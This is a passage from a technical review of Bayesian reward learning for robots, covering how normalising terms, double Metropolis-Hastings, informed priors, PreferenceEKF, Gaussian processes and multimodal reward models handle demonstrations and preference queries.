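| (1, 0) | 0.553 | 0.122 | 0.455 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.334 | 0.493 | 0.455 |
| (0, 1) | 0.075 | 0.331 | 0.062 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

The person picked the slowest drive available, which is evidence that they care about distance. Without Z(w), the hypothesis that they care only about speed still gets a third of the probability, because the demonstrated drive has a speed feature of 3 and the formula leaves out the faster alternatives.

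The result also depends on where the engineer puts the zero of each scale. If the speed feature were measured relative to 5, the drives would become (2,−2), (1,−1) and (0,0), and the third vector's share would fall from 33 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while the exact likelihood would not change. Subtracting the average features of the available trajectories first partly corrects this and takes little computation. In the example, the shares become 0.597, 0.268, 0.081 and 0.054, which are close to the exact ones.

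The missing term may also explain some of Palan and colleagues' results. Each extra demonstration adds the same bias, which could be why three demonstrations led to worse results than one in the reaching task. In the user study, the robot trained only on demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle and did not even reach for the goal. The uncentred formula can produce this error, whatever the person wants, if the arm is far from the obstacle in most motions. Palan and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting to the training scene, and their data aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

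### Three approximations

Hoegerman and Losey, in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, divide earlier robotics methods into those that ignore Z(w), those that estimate it from random trajectories, and those that replace it with a maximum.

Z(w) can be safely ignored only if it is the same for every w. For weight vectors of length one, Hoegerman and Losey say this requires the possible feature vectors to form a sphere centred at zero. A solid ball would also work, because trajectories only need to be spread equally in every direction. Real features rarely have this symmetry. Even if they did, Z(w) would still vary with the length of w, which matters for samples from the whole unit ball.

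The second approximation averages exp(β w·Φ) over N random trajectories. It converges to the correct value as N grows, but a small random set will probably miss the best trajectory. The resulting error is largest when β is high, because a few excellent trajectories then account for nearly all of the integral.

The maximum, by contrast, becomes exact as β grows, so it suits careful demonstrators. In Hoegerman and Losey's example of a robot holding a cup at some angle, random sampling with ten trajectories was more accurate than the maximum at β = 0.5 but less accurate at β = 5.

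With only two possible trajectories, the maximum turns the demonstration likelihood into min(1, exp(β w·ψ)), the same surrogate that some samplers use for preference answers. Like that surrogate, it ignores how much better the chosen trajectory is. In the table, the first two vectors receive equal probability because the demonstrated drive is best for both, although a person with weights (0.8, 0.6) would be nearly indifferent between all three drives.

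### Cancelling the term with an auxiliary trajectory

The exchange algorithm avoids computing Z(w) altogether. Each time the sampler proposes w′, it also draws an auxiliary trajectory ξ′ from P(ξ | w′), as if a person with those weights had given a demonstration. It then uses

exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)) / exp(β w′·Φ(ξ′))

in place of Z(w)/Z(w′). The description in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) is of a trade, in which the current parameters give up the real data and receive simulated data in return. As *Bayesian Strategies for Repulsive Spatial Point Processes* (2024) notes, the substitute is an unbiased estimate of the ratio it replaces.

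Suppose the sampler in the example is at (1,0) and proposes (0,1). The exact acceptance probability is 0.135. Without Z(w) the ratio is 2.72, so the sampler would always accept. With an auxiliary drive, the outcome depends on the draw:

| Auxiliary drive | Probability under (0,1) | Substitute for Z(w)/Z(w′) | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0.090 | 0.368 | 1 |
| (1, 4) | 0.245 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
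| (0, 5) | 0.665 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

A person who cares only about speed would usually demonstrate the fastest drive. When the auxiliary draw is that drive, the sampler almost always rejects the move, because the real demonstration is very different. The substitute averages 0.0498 over the draws, which equals Z(w)/Z(w′), and the acceptance probability is again 0.135. In general, the exchange algorithm accepts somewhat fewer moves than a chain with the exact ratio, but it still samples from the correct posterior.

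The auxiliary draw must be exact, though. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, say that exact sampling is impossible or too slow for most models of interest. Double Metropolis-Hastings, which *Bayesian Indirect Inference for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2020) credits to Liang (2010), uses a second Markov chain instead. In Hoegerman and Losey's version for robots, this inner chain starts at one of the demonstrations. It repeatedly proposes a nearby trajectory, accepts or rejects it according to its reward under w′, and returns the trajectory it ends on.

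An inner chain that is too short makes the robot learn too little from the demonstration. In the extreme case, with a single demonstration and no inner steps, the auxiliary trajectory is the demonstration itself, so every demonstration term cancels and the sampler returns the prior. Haran and colleagues warn that sample quality has no theoretical guarantees at practical chain lengths, and that the usual convergence checks do not detect this error.

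The algorithm as Hoegerman and Losey print it also mishandles K independent demonstrations, because it draws one auxiliary trajectory and counts it K times, when it needs K separate draws to cancel Z(w)ᴷ correctly. If the person in the example demonstrates the same drive three times, the sampler should accept the move from (1,0) to (0,1) with probability 0.0025. With one draw counted three times, it accepts with probability 0.091, about 37 times too often.

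None of these methods is necessary if the robot selects trajectories from a fixed pool that fairly represents what the person could have shown, because Z(w) is then a finite sum. For a pool of 50,000 trajectories, a 4,100-step chain needs 205 million evaluations, less than half the work of scoring 500,000 queries with 1,000 samples. A computer can also evaluate the 50,000 terms in each sum in parallel.

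### How well double Metropolis-Hastings worked

Hoegerman and Losey simulated a robot arm that pushes a box, closes a door or pours coffee, with two features per task. For each task, 100 simulated people with random reward weights gave three demonstrations, at two levels of consistency. The score was the distance between the true weights and the mean of the samples.

Double Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest average error in every task at both levels, and ignoring Z(w) had the highest. In the box task with less consistent people, the advantage of double Metropolis-Hastings over each of the three alternatives was statistically significant. The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly, which favours the method that approximates that model most closely. Error in the mean is also of little use for judging whether the samples have the right spread, which a robot needs to choose questions.

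Ten people then corrected a real robot arm by pushing it during three tasks with three or four features. The researchers first showed them the motion to teach, so the true weights were known. People often build on their previous correction, and treating a series of corrections as connected reduced the error. (The paper reports p < 0.001, but its F statistic of 10.1 corresponds to about 0.004.) When corrections were treated as connected, double Metropolis-Hastings had lower error and regret than all three alternatives (p < 0.001). This comparison avoids the counting problem, because a connected series has one normalising term and needs one auxiliary series.

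In the cup example, the method took 20 per cent longer than the sampling and maximum approximations for the same number of steps. That is a modest increase, at least when the robot can simulate its motions quickly. But Hoegerman and Losey did not combine the method with preference questions, which would require running the chain again after each answer. With 100 inner steps per proposal, a 4,100-step chain simulates 410,000 trajectories, so ten answers would take 4.1 million. A robot can avoid the repetition by sampling the demonstration posterior once, fitting a simple density to the samples, and using that density as the prior for every later chain.

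### Features the teacher neglected

A correct normalising term does not help if the demonstrator was not paying attention. Someone carrying coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that the demonstrations alone can't show whether this person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't thinking about it.

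They describe the problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient βᵢ, so that the exponent in the likelihood becomes Σ βᵢwᵢΦᵢ(ξ). When βᵢ is zero, wᵢ does not affect the probability of the demonstrations. But a learner that assumes one β for all features treats variation in Φᵢ across the demonstrations as evidence that wᵢ is small.

To find the neglected features, they measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. They compare this variance with reference values from simulated trajectories, some of which optimise the feature and some of which ignore it. They use a language model to filter out features that don't matter for the task. In this first paper, the robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published a few months later, it asks preference questions instead.

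### Building the informed prior

Merker and colleagues draw Metropolis-Hastings samples from the demonstration posterior and fit a Gaussian to them, with the samples' mean and covariance. They then change it separately for three groups of features:

- For well-taught features, they keep the fitted mean and covariance.
- For neglected features, they make the prior flat.
- For irrelevant features, they centre the prior on zero. Its precision (one over the variance) is the median precision of the well-taught features, multiplied by the share of ten language-model votes that called the feature irrelevant.

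They also remove all correlations between the groups. The unit ball keeps this partly flat prior a valid distribution.

Suppose the true weight on distance to the person is 0.5, but careless demonstrations have left the posterior for this weight with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior density is then about 25,000 times lower at the true weight than at the mean. If each answer is four times as probable under the true weight as under the mean, the robot needs eight answers to make up for the misleading prior.

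The robot would also be slow to ask about distance to the person. A query whose trajectories differ only by two units of that distance has an information gain of about 0.007 bits under this posterior. If the weight is instead uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8, the gain is 0.13 bits. Flattening the prior therefore leads the robot to ask about the neglected feature without changing the query objective.

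The robot can also name the neglected features and ask the person to focus on them. Its answer model then leaves out all the other features.

### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues tested the method on the coffee task and on a similar task with the same number of features, in which the arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person. They simulated ten demonstrations that neglected one or two relevant features, for 20 configurations in all, and repeated each configuration with five random seeds. The score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest.

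On average, the informed prior beat the standard demonstration posterior by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations did not account for either distance to the person or where the utensil pointed. Because that is the best result from many comparisons, the averages better indicate what a designer can expect.

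Shrinking only the irrelevant weights improved on the standard method, but by less than the full informed prior did. Keeping the standard posterior and choosing questions about the neglected features was also slower than using the full informed prior, presumably because the misleading evidence stayed in the posterior.

The unmodified Gaussian fit did worse than the standard posterior, so the informed prior improved results even though the Gaussian fit hurt them. Setting βᵢ to zero for neglected features in the demonstration likelihood itself would probably avoid that loss, because it makes the likelihood flat in those directions and preserves the shape of the posterior in the others. The sampler would then have to handle Z(w) in every chain. Merker and colleagues did not test this version.

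The method depends on correctly identifying which features the demonstrations neglected. When it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started with a lower score, so it needed the answers to the preference queries to make up the difference.

### When some weights grow, others must shrink

Explanations did not help reliably in simulation. With one neglected feature, the informed prior's score with explanations peaked after a few questions and then fell. The standard method's score levelled off lower with explanations about the truly neglected features than without explanations.

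Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to keeping the weights in the unit ball, which forces the well-taught weights to shrink as the neglected ones grow. For example, if two well-taught weights are both 0.6 and a third, neglected weight grows to 0.8, the first two must shrink to about 0.42 each because their combined length can be at most 0.6.

They suggest adding more features to the explanation as the robot resolves the neglected ones. A higher rationality coefficient for the answers might also help, because a smaller weight could then explain equally consistent answers.

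### The study with 12 people

The user study used the coffee task to compare the standard and informed priors, each with and without explanations. The program resampled the posterior after every answer. All 12 participants tried all four combinations, answering ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person.

Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). Used alone, each helped about as much as the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The prior had no detectable effect on ease or workload.

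Explanations therefore worked better with people than in simulation. One likely reason is that the simulated people could easily weigh four features at once, so they benefited less from being told what to focus on. The study also stopped at ten questions per task, which may have been too few for the unit ball to do much harm.

The conditions were also favourable in other ways. Instead of giving their own demonstrations, all participants started from the same simulated set, and the program had the correct diagnosis of which feature that set neglected. The researchers also told participants the four objectives and showed them good trajectories. The study is good evidence that the prior and explanations help when the diagnosis is right, but it did not test the whole process with a person's own demonstrations.

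Merker and colleagues also tested learned rewards on a real Franka arm carrying a knife near a stove and a cat, after ten questions for each reward. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to the cat than the informed prior did. When the demonstrations had neglected the blade's direction, even random questions led to similar behaviour, partly because the pool contained many trajectories that pointed the knife in different directions.

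## What happens when the reward is a neural network or has several modes?

The methods described so far rely on the reward having only a few weights and its posterior having a single peak. A neural network reward has thousands of weights, and its posterior usually has many peaks. When several people answer the questions and disagree, the posterior can have several peaks even if each person's reward is linear.

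### Why more parameters weaken both methods

The networks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Each network scores the robot's state at every time step, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of those scores. With 17 inputs, each network has 5,377 parameters.

Under the 2.4²/d rule, a typical step of a random-walk sampler changes each parameter by 1.2 posterior standard deviations when there are four parameters, but by only 0.033 when there are 5,377. The chain therefore needs about 1,300 times as many steps per independent sample. It would also have to estimate a proposal covariance with 29 million entries from its past samples.

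Each sampling step also takes far more computation with a neural network reward. With 60 answers about pairs of 50-step trajectories, evaluating one proposal requires 6,000 passes through the network, or about 31 million multiplications. A linear reward with four features requires 240 multiplications, because the sampler can compute each pair's feature difference in advance.

The network's posterior is also not log-concave. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so each peak has a huge number of copies. These copies are harmless because they give the same rewards. But other peaks can represent different rewards, and a chain may never move between them.

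Reweighting has a different problem, because the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the information in the answers. Suppose the answers reduce the standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution by a fifth in every direction without moving its centre. With eight parameters, reweighting keeps 57 per cent of the effective sample size. With 200 parameters it keeps about a millionth, so an effective sample size of 100 would need some 100 million particles. On average, narrowing all 200 directions this much takes about 64 bits, or roughly 130 answers at half a bit each. Those answers would normally move the centre too, so reweighting would need even more particles.

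### Sampling only the last layer

One compromise is to train the whole network in the ordinary way and then sample only its last layer. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) does this for Atari games with a method called Bayesian REX. The network turns each game screen into 64 numbers, and the reward is their weighted sum. After training, the program freezes everything except the 64 weights, so the reward is again w·Φ(ξ), but the network has learned the features and an engineer doesn't have to design them.

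The network learned its features partly from the preferences and partly from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next state or the player's action. Brown and colleagues added these tasks because features trained only on a few preferences may overfit.

The program computes the features of each demonstration once and stores them, so the chain never has to run the network. With 66 preferences, one for each pair of 12 demonstrations, the program drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which has to solve the game again for every proposed reward, would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

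The 100,000 samples are successive positions of a Metropolis chain, so they are far from independent. In most of the games, the proposal added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight and rescaled the vector to length one. If the posterior were nearly flat over the sphere, 200,000 such steps would be equivalent to only about 80 independent samples, though a narrower posterior would yield more.

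The samples were still useful because they revealed disagreement that a single estimate of the reward would have hidden. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average predicted reward, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. The policy scored zero, but it kept the game running for nearly 100,000 steps, and the learned reward was apparently higher for long games. The 5th percentile of its predicted reward across the samples was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player.

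Bayesian REX did not use active queries, and Brown and colleagues presented this as an advantage. They had all the preferences before sampling started. In one test with the game Breakout, they added two hand-picked trajectories, one from a policy that did nothing and one from a policy optimised for the learned reward. Ranking these against the demonstrations corrected the predictions for both policies, which suggests that well-chosen queries would have helped.

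Last-layer sampling treats the learned features as certain. If the network has not learned to detect something the person cares about, no choice of last-layer weights can represent it. Every sample will then leave it out, and an information gain score computed from those samples won't lead the robot to ask about it.

### A Kalman filter in 200 dimensions

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık take a different approach, called PreferenceEKF. It allows parameters throughout the network to vary, but only in 200 directions:

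θ = Az + θ*

Here θ contains all the network's parameters, θ* is a fixed starting point, A is a fixed matrix, and z is a vector of 200 numbers. To find the directions that form the columns of A, the program trains the network on eight labelled queries for 420 steps and saves the parameters at every second step after the first 20, which gives 200 saved versions. It then computes the columns with a singular value decomposition of these versions and uses the last version as θ*.

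The filter represents its uncertainty about z as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The covariance has 40,000 entries, compared with 29 million for the full network. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the Gaussian. This is a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, and it approximates a curved measurement function by a straight line. If y is 1 when the person picks the first trajectory and 0 otherwise, the update is:

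1. Compute p̂, the Bradley-Terry probability of picking the first trajectory, for the network at the mean μ.
2. Compute H, the gradient of that probability with respect to z.
3. Compute the gain K = ΣHᵀ/(HΣHᵀ + V), where V is a fixed noise variance.
4. Replace μ with μ + K(y − p̂), and Σ with Σ − KHΣ.

The filter also adds a little variance to Σ before each update to keep the posterior from becoming too narrow as answers accumulate. In practice, it repeats the straight-line approximation five times per answer.

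Each update uses only the newest answer, so the filter doesn't need to store earlier ones and its updates don't slow down over time. To choose a question, the program draws 100 values of z from the Gaussian, turns each into a network, and computes the information gain of the candidate queries from the networks' predictions. The draws are independent and need no burn-in. They can't collapse, because the program makes new ones for every question.

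The driving example shows how the update works if the filter is applied directly to the two reward weights. Suppose μ is zero and both variances and V are 0.07, the values used in the paper. For the query ψ = (2,0), p̂ is 0.5, H is (0.5, 0) and the gain for the distance weight is 0.4. If the person picks the first trajectory, the mean distance weight rises to 0.2 and its variance falls to 0.056. The speed weight does not change.

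With the same Gaussian prior, the exact Bradley-Terry posterior has a mean of only 0.066 and a variance of 0.066. The filter moves about three times too far because it assumes a variance of 0.07, while an answer with an even chance has a variance of 0.25. Setting V to 0.25 almost exactly reproduces the correct posterior. An active learner asks many questions whose answers are hard to predict, so a V of 0.07 should make the filter overconfident in general. Zhou and Bıyık chose their noise settings by trial and found that performance was sensitive to all of them.

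### How well it learned

The main experiment used 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. For each task, Zhou and Bıyık ran every method with 12 random seeds and 60 questions. Simulated people answered the questions and made mistakes roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the time. The score was the log-likelihood of the answers to 3,000 test queries.

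They compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods:

- A deep ensemble, which trains five separate networks.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to get varied predictions.
- A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network.
- Last-layer MCMC, which uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the no-U-turn rule.

All the methods except the ensemble used 100 sampled models. The table compares the area under each learning curve. A larger area means the model predicted the test answers better over the whole series.

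| Method | PreferenceEKF's lead over it | Its own gain from active instead of random questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | – | 0.01 (p = 0.077) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.01 (p = 0.064) | 0.03 (p < 0.001) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.12 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.04 (p = 0.011) |
| Dropout | 0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.02 (p = 0.825) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four other methods and matched the fourth, last-layer MCMC. Part of its lead came from a better start, as it often predicted much better than the others before the first of the 60 questions. Choosing questions actively did not significantly improve its learning. The experiment therefore supports the filter more as a way to fit a reward than as a way to choose questions.

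PreferenceEKF still did best when every method used five models, so the difference in the number of models doesn't explain its lead over the ensemble. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood stayed between −0.22 and −0.29 as the number of samples rose from 5 to 150, with no clear trend. This suggests that a small number of samples can be enough, at least when the draws are independent. None of the driving and manipulation studies varied the number of samples.

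Calibration measures whether predicted probabilities match how often people give each answer. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Both scores come from one task and three seeds. Diagrams pooled over all the tasks also suggest that PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated, so the small noise variance may do less harm in practice than in the driving example.

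When Zhou and Bıyık trained control policies on the learned rewards, all the active methods produced policies of similar quality, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour.

### What the speed comparison says about MCMC

PreferenceEKF was about five times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than last-layer MCMC. The paper's run-time table shows an even larger gap for MCMC, which took 780 minutes compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF. The other methods reprocess all past answers after each new one, and MCMC ran for 520 iterations each time.

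It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to MCMC itself. At 520 iterations per answer, 60 answers take 31,200 iterations, which would run in less than two minutes at the speed of Bayesian REX. The two samplers aren't directly comparable, because the no-U-turn sampler computes many gradients per iteration while a Metropolis step computes none. Still, the last layer has only about 65 parameters, so the 780 minutes are probably due as much to the program as to the method.

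The result is also not evidence against Metropolis sampling for linear rewards, because the experiment did not include a Metropolis sampler or a reward with a few hand-designed features. For such a reward, a chain of 4,100 steps after 60 answers takes 246,000 evaluations of the answer model, which is quick. The chain can also approximate the exact posterior as closely as needed, while PreferenceEKF always replaces it with a Gaussian. Even for neural networks, MCMC was slower than PreferenceEKF but predicted about as well.

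In further tests, the filter's run time grew more slowly with network size than that of the ensemble or dropout. The filter also learned from camera images, but there it updated only the last few layers and used a pretrained network to process the images. Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of today's foundation models.

### What the Gaussian form gives up

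A Gaussian has one peak and is symmetric around it, so it can't represent a posterior that is skewed or one in which two very different rewards are both plausible.

In the basic filter, the new covariance doesn't depend on which answer the person gave. A surprising answer moves the mean further than an expected one, but both reduce the uncertainty by the same amount. Under the exact posterior, a surprising answer can increase the uncertainty, for instance by making an explanation plausible again after earlier answers had made it unlikely.

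The filter also linearises each answer around the mean at the time and then discards the answer, so a poor early approximation stays in the Gaussian. A new Markov chain instead evaluates every answer exactly at each point it visits. The 200 directions are also fixed, so no answer can move the network outside them.

If two people with opposite preferences answer the same question, the filter's mean ends up between their preferences. After many such answers, the Gaussian becomes narrow around a reward under which the two trajectories are equally good, although neither person thinks they are. Zhou and Bıyık say that their method is designed mainly for a single person. On preferences collected from many people online, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, and none learned faster by choosing questions actively. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that disagreement among these people may be the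 reason.

### Gaussian processes avoid sampling w

A reward can be nonlinear without being a neural network. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution directly on the reward function, so there is no weight vector w to sample. Before the first answer, the rewards of any set of trajectories have a joint Gaussian distribution, and trajectories with similar features have strongly correlated rewards.

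In the mini-golf task, where a shot's features are its speed and angle, a Gaussian process can represent a player whose favourite target is in the middle.

An answer makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so Bıyık and colleagues use a Laplace approximation. The approximation suits this model better than it suits a neural network, because the posterior over the reward values is log-concave and so has only one peak. The program can then score a query from the means and covariance of the two trajectories' rewards. Sampling would be awkward because each new trajectory would need its own draws from the Gaussian process, whereas one sample of w gives the reward of every trajectory.

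The method assumes a small number of features to keep the computation manageable. It also has to work with the rewards of all the trajectories the person has compared. After 60 answers, the covariance matrix is 120 by 120, which is easy to handle, but it grows as the person answers more questions.

### When people disagree

A nonlinear reward still describes one set of preferences, so Bıyık treats nonlinear and multimodal rewards as separate problems. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, the top one usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom one holds toys. People disagree about which shelf is best, and the robot doesn't know who gave each answer.

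Their model has several reward vectors w₁, …, w_J, one for each type of person, and a share α_j for each type. If the questions were pairs, the probability of picking the first trajectory would be

P(first trajectory) = Σⱼ αⱼ / (1 + exp(−wⱼ·ψ))

Pairwise comparisons are not always enough to tell the types apart. Suppose half the people rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Their answers about any two shelves then split evenly, as if everyone chose at random. Full rankings reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders appear. Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank six trajectories at a time, which in theory is enough to identify two types.

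With answers from 100 simulated pairs of people, the two-type model's error fell over the course of 15 rankings, while a model with a single reward did not improve.

### Sampling a posterior with several peaks

The mixture posterior is not log-concave because the type labels are arbitrary. If the pair (w₁, w₂) fits the answers well, then so does (w₂, w₁) with the shares swapped too. At the midpoint between these two points, both types have the same reward vector. Log-concavity would require this midpoint to be at least as plausible as the original pair, even when the answers show that people strongly disagree.

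Myers and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with two equally common types and a single feature, so each type has one weight. The robot asks the same question twice, about two options whose features differ by 100, and receives opposite answers. The we  weight pairs (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) both give these answers a combined probability of 0.25. At the midpoint between them, (0.25, 0.25), the probability is about 10⁻¹¹. A random walk can cross from one peak to the other only through a narrow gap where both weights are near zero.

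They therefore run 100 Metropolis chains in parallel, each for 200 steps, and keep only the last position of each chain. In the one-feature example, 100 short chains covered the two peaks much more evenly than a single chain with the same total number of steps.

However, this method may not sample each peak in proportion to its probability. A short chain usually ends in a peak near its starting point. If one of two peaks holds 90 per cent of the probability but half the chains start near the other, about half the samples will come from the smaller peak instead of 10 per cent. The method works well for peaks that differ only in their labels, because they have equal probability. It is less reliable when the peaks represent different explanations of the answers.

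The program also approximates the information gain it uses to choose questions. Six trajectories have 720 possible rankings, so it draws one simulated ranking from each of the 100 samples and estimates the gain from those.

The approach worked with real people. In one study, 24 participants ranked simulated spacecraft landings. For each ranking, the researchers randomly told them to favour either a soft landing or the longest possible time in the air. Information gain needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings than random selection to predict new answers equally well. In the banana task, 13 pairs of people gave their own preferences, and information gain needed about 10 per cent fewer rankings. It learned significantly faster in both studies (p < 0.05). However, the disagreement in the spacecraft study was artificial, and the designer has to choose the number of types in advance.

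### Could particles replace the Gaussian?

Zhou and Bıyık suggest that particle filters could extend PreferenceEKF to people who disagree, but warn that this may make the updates less efficient. Particles can represent several peaks at once, which a single Gaussian cannot do.

In 200 dimensions, the loss could be severe, since even a modest narrowing of the posterior might require 100 million particles. Moving the particles after resampling would reduce that number, but the program would then have to store all the answers and run the network on them for every move, losing the filter's main advantages. Keeping a few Gaussians, one for each peak, might be a better compromise, but the paper does not test this.

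A better filter would not be enough if the robot only asked people to compare two trajectories, because it may not be able to tell from their answers that there are different types of people. The robot would also need rankings, or a record of who gave each answer. With that record and enough answers from each person, it could learn a separate reward for each of them, and the posterior over each linear reward would again have a single peak.
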